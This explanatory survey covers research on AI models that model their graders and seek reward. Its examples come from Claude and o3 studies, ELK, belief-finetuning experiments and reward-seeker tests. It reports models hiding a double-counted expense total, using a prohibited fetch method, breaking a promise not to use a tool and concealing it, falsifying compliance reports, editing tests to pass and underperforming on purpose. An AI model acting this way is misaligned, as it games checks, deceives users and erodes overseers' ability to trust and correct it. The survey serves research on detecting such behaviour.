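The true rates could be much higher or lower than these. If a model thinks about its grader at 1% of the points in an episode, a sample of fifty random points would detect this only about 40% of the time, so the true share of such episodes could be much higher than 5%. But if one flagged description is enough to count an episode, and the tools wrongly flag one description in a thousand, they would flag 4.9% of episodes in which the model never thought about a grader. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, though other early experiments gave its researchers some confidence that the awareness isn't just an artifact of the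 translator.

Another worry is that Claude models do much of the judging. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to the evaluation as a whole, arguing that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. If Claude models tend to infer graders where there are none, a Claude classifier may do the same when it interprets other models' activations.

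Early snapshots of Opus 4.8 also reasoned openly about graders that nobody had mentioned. When one snapshot had to schedule a social media post for a business, it listed what the grader probably checks. Another had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user what to do, it considered whether the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model.

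### Grader awareness in coding environments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one network with two sets of safeguards. Its researchers studied a different version of the network from the one they released, so the results may not carry over exactly. They sorted the network's coding environments by the risk that a model could raise its reward by exploiting a language-model grader. Grader awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and almost all the exploitative cases occurred there. Most cases of awareness were *nominal*, meaning the model only registered that a grader existed.

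They checked these results with a second method, a *probe*, which looks for one particular direction in the activations. To find the direction, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "The Assistant is writing code" and at the end of a longer version, which might add that this is a training episode and that a language model will judge the style. Write a_plain and a_graded for the two sets of activations. The direction, and the score of any point t in an episode, are then

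v = a_graded − a_plain

score(t) = cos(a_t − ā, v)

where ā is the average of all the activations collected. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so it is high when the activations at t differ from the average in the same way that the longer prompt differs from the plain one.

Probe scores were higher in the high-risk environments, and within those environments they were higher in the episodes that the translator had flagged as grader-aware. Since the probe involves no generated text, this makes it much less likely that the translator's output was entirely fabricated. A third method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, gave no usable measure of grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that the concept may be too complex for any one feature to capture, or that its procedure for interpreting the features was inadequate.

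During training, awareness rose in the high-risk environments on every measure tracked, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also recorded a rise, but it flagged far fewer episodes than the translator did. A constant rate of false alarms could not produce this pattern, although a tool might give more false alarms in environments that look more like tests.

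### Suppressing the representation

These findings are all correlational, but an evaluator representation must also affect what the agent does. To test for such an effect, the researchers subtracted some of the grader direction from the network's activations at every layer while the model worked, keeping the amount small enough that the general quality of its output barely changed. As a control, they used a direction derived from two sentences about a train, one in which it arrives at a station and one in which it leaves.

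Anthropic measured three habits in how the model presented its work: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it was following the user's instructions. All three became less common in the high-risk environments when the researchers suppressed grader awareness. The reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. The model's approach to the programming itself changed little, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

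This is the best evidence so far that a language model contains an evaluator representation in the full sense, because changing an internal state that concerns the grader changes what the model writes. However, reward fell most when the researchers used the most specific direction, and some of their prompts mentioned a *style* that exploits a judge. A direction taken from such a prompt may contain information about the style as well as the judge, so removing it could weaken the stylistic habits directly, regardless of how the model represents being graded.

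Another experiment in the same card suggests that the habits have more than one cause. When the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. If awareness alone had caused the habits, it should have fallen about as much as they did.

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of real coding work inside the company. The model therefore responds to something that distinguishes its training environments from real work. One would expect this of an agent that had learned to track whether an evaluator is present, but the environments differ from real work in many other ways.

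### Later models

Grader awareness is still present in later models. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic applied the translator to transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot. In some, the model internally represented its task as having a grader or a hidden test. Because Anthropic only examined flagged transcripts, this doesn't show how common the representation is overall.

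In one of these transcripts, the model auditing expenses found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and mention the overlap. At the same points in the text, the translator produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

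Similar signs appeared outside training. While Anthropic's staff were using a near-final version of Opus 5, it fetched a web page by a method its instructions prohibited. The translator's descriptions suggested that the model was speculating about how a grader would see this, although nobody was grading it. So the model may expect to be graded even when no grader exists.

A model that thinks about a grader doesn't always exploit it. Anthropic also screened 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. In 16 of them, the model found a way to score more points but decided not to use it because it considered the method a hack or contrary to the spirit of the task.

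How often models' outputs mention being tested has not followed a steady trend. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's outputs mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessors' did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Such mentions were less frequent in Opus 5, released in July, than in Sonnet 5, for reasons Anthropic couldn't identify. In September, Anthropic reported that outputs from the model behind Fable 5.1 mentioned graders about as often as those from Opus 5 on matched coding tasks, and more often in coding environments than in alignment environments.

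### Why the representations form

No theorem requires these representations, so something else must explain them. Pretraining explains part of it, since models learn the concept of a grader from the text they are trained on. This fits the finding that o3 mentioned evaluation far more as reinforcement learning went on but hardly improved at recognising it. Pretraining doesn't explain the increase, because it was complete before reinforcement learning began.

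The update rule for reinforcement learning can explain the increase. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a task include a thought about the grader, and these attempts score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.5. The overall average is 0.502, so attempts with the thought score 0.098 above it on average, and the rest score 0.002 below. The update makes everything in the better attempts more likely, including the thought. On average, it would not change the probability of a thought that neither affected the score nor accompanied anything that did.

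Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that metagaming helps models earn reward in a wide range of environments, so enough training might produce it in any sufficiently capable model. Thinking about the grader may help a model decide what a vague task requires, much as a student with an ambiguous exam question considers what the examiner had in mind. The benefit need not come from cheating, as they observed very little successful cheating in o3's training environments while metagaming increased.

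The variety of graders in training may also be part of the reason. A model trained with only one grader can learn a fixed habit that suits it. A model trained with hundreds would need a habit for each, or it could learn to work out what a grader rewards, which would also help with new graders. That skill helps only if the task contains clues to what the grader rewards. This is consistent with grader awareness being concentrated in environments where Anthropic thought the grader was easy to exploit. If a grader applies a complicated mixture of criteria to realistic requests, guessing the criteria may be harder than doing what the user wants.

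These explanations all assume that the thoughts influence behaviour. But the thoughts could also be rationalisations, with the model using talk of graders to excuse something it was already inclined to do. The late o3 snapshot that dismissed a warning as a bluff may be an example. Another may be an episode from the Mythos 5 card, in which the model found a finished solution in a project's history and used it. In its notes the model excused this as ordinary engineering, but the translator described unspoken reasoning that was about the grader and had to *look* like good engineering practice.

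The suppression experiment suggests that rationalisation isn't the complete explanation, because removing an excuse that came after a decision shouldn't change the decision. But this evidence covers only habits of presentation. Nobody has yet shown in the same way that a representation of the grader causes a model to use a leaked solution or to report a total it has identified as wrong.

### Objections from critics

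Some critics think that metagaming is too poorly defined to study. They argue that a language model receives only text, and that any capable model will reason about where the text came from and what its writer wanted. If a prompt describes an artificial situation with an obvious opportunity to cheat, inferring that it is a test is ordinary reading comprehension. They also see no clear boundary between the scenario and what lies outside it. Even to avoid metagaming, a model would have to reason about what its evaluators count as metagaming.

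A transcript accompanying the o3 study illustrates the problem. The model had to say whether a question was part of its developers' process for overseeing it. It could hardly answer without reasoning about oversight, yet the researchers presented its reasoning as an example of how tangled metagaming can become.

Defenders of the concept of metagaming accept that it is loosely defined but point to clearer cases. For example, a model told not to use code on an ordinary task may comply because a monitor might notice, even though no monitor appears in the task. The definition matters less for whether models represent their evaluators, since a model that infers a grader from ordinary clues still represents one. But it does affect the reported percentages of metagaming, which are higher if routine guesses about what a user wants are counted.

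Another objection comes from a critic who works with these models daily and reports that they don't behave like agents bent on reward, which would be far more annoying and much less useful. To this critic, the models' faults look like reflexes that earned reward in training. A user can tell a model that a habit is unwelcome, and the model will agree and then do it again. If the habit served a plan to please whoever is judging, the model should have stopped when told.

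Other users disagree and say that models regularly cheat on routine programming work. The critic accepts that some models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, at least in experiments. The two sides still disagree about how much of a model's behaviour works this way, and the Fable 5 results are consistent with both views. The habits of presentation depended only partly on grader awareness, which was low in real use. Users might therefore see mainly reflexes, even if the model had first produced the same behaviour with a grader in mind. Researchers have since begun to separate reflexes from behaviour aimed at a grader more directly, by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes too.

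## Does having a model of the evaluator mean acting for its approval?

An agent may be able to predict what its evaluator will approve without using the prediction to choose its actions, and it may use the prediction without aiming at approval. For example, a language model that can predict that a grader will dislike a long report may still write one because the user asked for it, and the prediction then has no effect on its choice. Another model, which has not been told what length its user wants, may treat the grader's dislike of long reports as evidence of the user's preference and write a short one. This second model uses the prediction, but it aims to satisfy the user and would ignore the grader's preference if it learned that the user's was different.

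A model that aims at approval would follow the grader even then. It may seek approval *terminally*, as an end in itself, or *instrumentally*, as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Researchers sometimes train a similar aim into a model on purpose. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model that exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so, so that others can test auditing methods on it.

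Suppose the user and the grader both preferred short reports throughout training. The table shows what each of four agents writes in that case, and what it writes after learning something new.

| What guides the agent's choice | User and grader both prefer short reports | The agent learns only that the grader now prefers long ones | The agent learns that the grader prefers long reports and the user short ones |
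|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | short | short | short |
| The user's wishes, which it knows independently | short | short | short |
| The user's wishes, which it infers from the grader | short | long | short |
| The grader's approval | short | long | long |

All four agents earn the same score in training. To identify the one that aims at approval, an experimenter has to make the user and the grader disagree and make sure the agent knows they disagree.

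### The human simulator and the direct translator

The same ambiguity arises when developers train a model to answer questions honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake could look just as good. The system must take the swap into account to predict the video, so developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

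Developers could add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the system's internal state, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person is right, so they have the same training loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. They disagree when a plan fools the person, which is when developers most need the truth.

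The human simulator answers using a model of its evaluator, which the direct translator doesn't need. Human labelling mistakes favour the simulator in training. If a person labels 1,000 videos and gets 10 wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but a direct translator that knows the truth matches only 990.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an evaluator that rewards whichever answer it thinks most likely, and agents that respond optimally to every change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every such agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own honest ones. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may be an agent that gives the evaluator's answers, provided the evaluator would make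 mistakes elsewhere and the training method cannot favor an honest agent over an equally capable dishonest one.

For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or incorrect and get every label right. An agent could learn from these labels to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer will call it correct. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

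The earlier theorem that adaptable agents must learn a causal model of their environment took the agent's goal as given. Friedl and colleagues drop that assumption, which leaves the goal open. An agent that knows exactly how its evaluator reaches a verdict may either answer honestly or give the answer the evaluator would give.

The theorems describe an agent's answers and don't establish its motives. If the engineer wrongly passes any heavily commented code, an agent may learn that such code is correct. It then repeats the engineer's mistakes without representing the engineer.

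### Attempts to get the honest answer

Christiano and colleagues proposed training methods and then tried to describe a case in which each would fail. In one method, a person operates the vault, plans some tampering that an observer might miss, and labels the resulting video. The human simulator would have to imitate a more thorough observer, but it could still miss tampering that relied on physics no person knows. In another method, AI assistants teach people whatever the system has learned, but this might take far more computation than training the system did.

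The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, later ran a prize for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend closely on the system's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person watching the video would consider.

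Other researchers have looked in a model's activations for signals of whether a statement is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work from 2022 and 2023 that found such signals even when the model's text was misleading. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only training that depends on behaviour. But a signal for "true" and a signal for "people think this is true" match on every statement that people judge correctly. To tell them apart, researchers need statements that people get wrong and some other way of knowing the answer.

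*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using the model's knowledge of evaluators instead of avoiding it. Its method trains a language model on evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and in deployment prompts it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This works only if the model extrapolates beyond the evaluators it trained with. If it takes "ideal" to mean the best of them, it will repeat that evaluator's mistakes.

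### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experimenters can also create the disagreement that was missing from training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define *reward-seeking* as representing the grader and letting beliefs about what it rewards guide behaviour. They measure it by changing those beliefs and observing how much the behaviour changes.

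The simplest way to change a model's belief about what the grader prefers would be to state the preference in the prompt. However, the experiment needed beliefs that were false and often absurd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop, and a model would probably not believe them. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test. In one trial that used prompts, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Such a model looks loyal to users although it is seeking the grader's approval.

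Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which means further training a finished model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a claim as true. Their documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so they gave the model no behaviour to copy.

They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. For one copy, the grader rewarded some feature f and another authority D preferred its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If R is the share of outputs that have the feature, then

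gap = R(grader prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than it follows D. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, half about each authority.

Højmark and colleagues added a second authority because of a problem in early trials, which taught models the preference of only one. When they ran these trials on models they had trained to please a known authority, the models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. An agent that infers its user's wishes from the grader is also attributing one party's preferences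 to another.

When the documents also state what D wants, the model doesn't need to infer D's wishes from the grader. It could still side with the grader over the leadership because it treats the grader as a guide to what users want. The researchers therefore also tested conflicts between the grader and users and, as a control, between the grader and a fictional European law.

### Siding with the grader

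Most of the comparisons involved matters of taste in Python programming, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a single compact expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or stop when one occurs. The researchers tested four snapshots of o3 from the reinforcement learning run in which metagaming had increased.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late snapshots, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. This counts against later snapshots just being better at absorbing documents or more obedient to any authority, because those gaps should then have grown too.

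The researchers also tested honesty. The model has to finish a programming task that requires a file-editing tool, which it can use only with administrator rights. A supervisor grants these rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

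| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other for the late snapshot, compared with about twice as high for the early snapshot.

In one transcript, the late snapshot's reasoning included both that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure and that the tests would fail unless it edited the file. The snapshot then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. In a second test, in which the model could falsify a compliance report, the gap was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

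The late snapshot could predict a grader, and its beliefs about the grader also changed what it did. It usually followed the grader over its developers' stated wishes, as a model that aims at approval would.

### Tests on models with known leanings

To check that the method did not always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models whose leanings they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader by the method's measure.

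The researchers attribute this to the training of that version, which was the least successful of the three, and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. A bias in the documents could also have contributed. The method still detected that this version had moved towards the user compared with the original.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, learning to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 became reward-seeking less readily. The documents were also about OpenAI, which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, has less reason to regard as its developer.

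The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general, as well as teaching them one trick. A model can still cheat merely out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, points out that a reward-seeker can behave well if it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

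### How far the results go

The o3 snapshots came from a single training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the lack of safety training can't fully explain the results, because the released version of gpt-oss-120b also leaned towards the grader.

The trend across the run was clear on short Python tasks and on the task with the promise, but weaker and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents while working, even though they could answer direct questions about them. A small gap may therefore mean that the model didn't recall the grader's preferences, not that it would have ignored them.

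Both sets of documents brought the early snapshot's rate of broken promises well below its level before it learned from them, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. In the late snapshot, the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task left the rate near its original level, possibly because the model already assumed this about graders. The belief that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. Changing the late snapshot's beliefs about the grader therefore made a model that usually broke its promise much more honest, rather than making an honest model dishonest.

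Each reported rate comes from one round of finetuning. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. But any two of these runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

Finetuning may also change more than the intended belief. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a test. The researchers wanted to see whether it would underperform to protect itself. Sometimes it instead concluded that it had already lost the abilities, and underperformed because it believed it couldn't do well.

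One reader who commented on the experiment asked whether the method works only because developers don't yet train models to distrust such documents. A member of the team agreed that this helps and suspected that the method might fail on more capable models, which could notice that the documents are false. Another reader thought a strict company policy on quotation marks was so strange that models would give it little weight, which would favour the grader. This could inflate the gap for a single snapshot, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew during training, because every snapshot learned from the same kind of documents. The same reader pointed out that the experiment measures only behaviour and doesn't identify the internal features responsible. Anthropic's work on activations partly addresses this, but for different models.

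The team has released its documents, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. A separate study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), gives some reason for caution about the method. It tried to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to cheat on tasks starts to misbehave in other ways. The study trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour, and the title attributes this failure to shallow beliefs.

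*Shallow Beliefs* mixed its documents with an equal amount of ordinary text and marked each document with a tag. Højmark and colleagues did neither, because both measures make a model less likely to bring up what it has learned. A belief might also be strong enough to change how a model writes code but too weak to change what it learns from later training.

### Approval as an end or a means

The experiment can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because in both cases its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that current reward-seeking is probably closer to the first kind. It proposes a further experiment that would change a model's beliefs about the grader's power instead of the grader's preferences. A model that pleases graders only to avoid retraining should lose interest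 in their approval once it believes that scores no longer affect retraining, whereas a model that values approval for its own sake should keep seeking it.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that very different motives could lead to about equally good scores in training. A model might want reward for its own sake, it might perform well to gain the influence it needs for a long-term goal, or it might have a mix of other motives that together happen to earn a high score. The argument for expecting a model to want reward for its own sake is that this takes less reasoning. A model with a long-term goal has to work out each time that pleasing the grader serves that goal. This reasoning may fade away or never develop if it never changes what the model does in training.

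The difference matters most when oversight ends. Once graders can no longer affect its goal, a model that sought approval instrumentally has no reason to keep pleasing them. It's harder to predict what a terminal reward-seeker would do with no grader present, although Redwood thinks it might act as if it were still in training.

Developers can't easily train either kind away, because a reward-seeker can score as well as a model that shares their aims. Penalising a bad action may teach the model only that this grader penalises it.

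Redwood Research suggests looking for reward-seekers with *honest tests*. Developers give a model real control over its own training in an isolated system, and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about its present reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if the developers then won't release it. A model that wants influence later has a reason to behave well and pass. Reward-seekers may also pass if they don't believe the offer, and training models on the test could teach them not to believe it. Such training could also favour models that want to be deployed more than they want reward, which are harder to detect.
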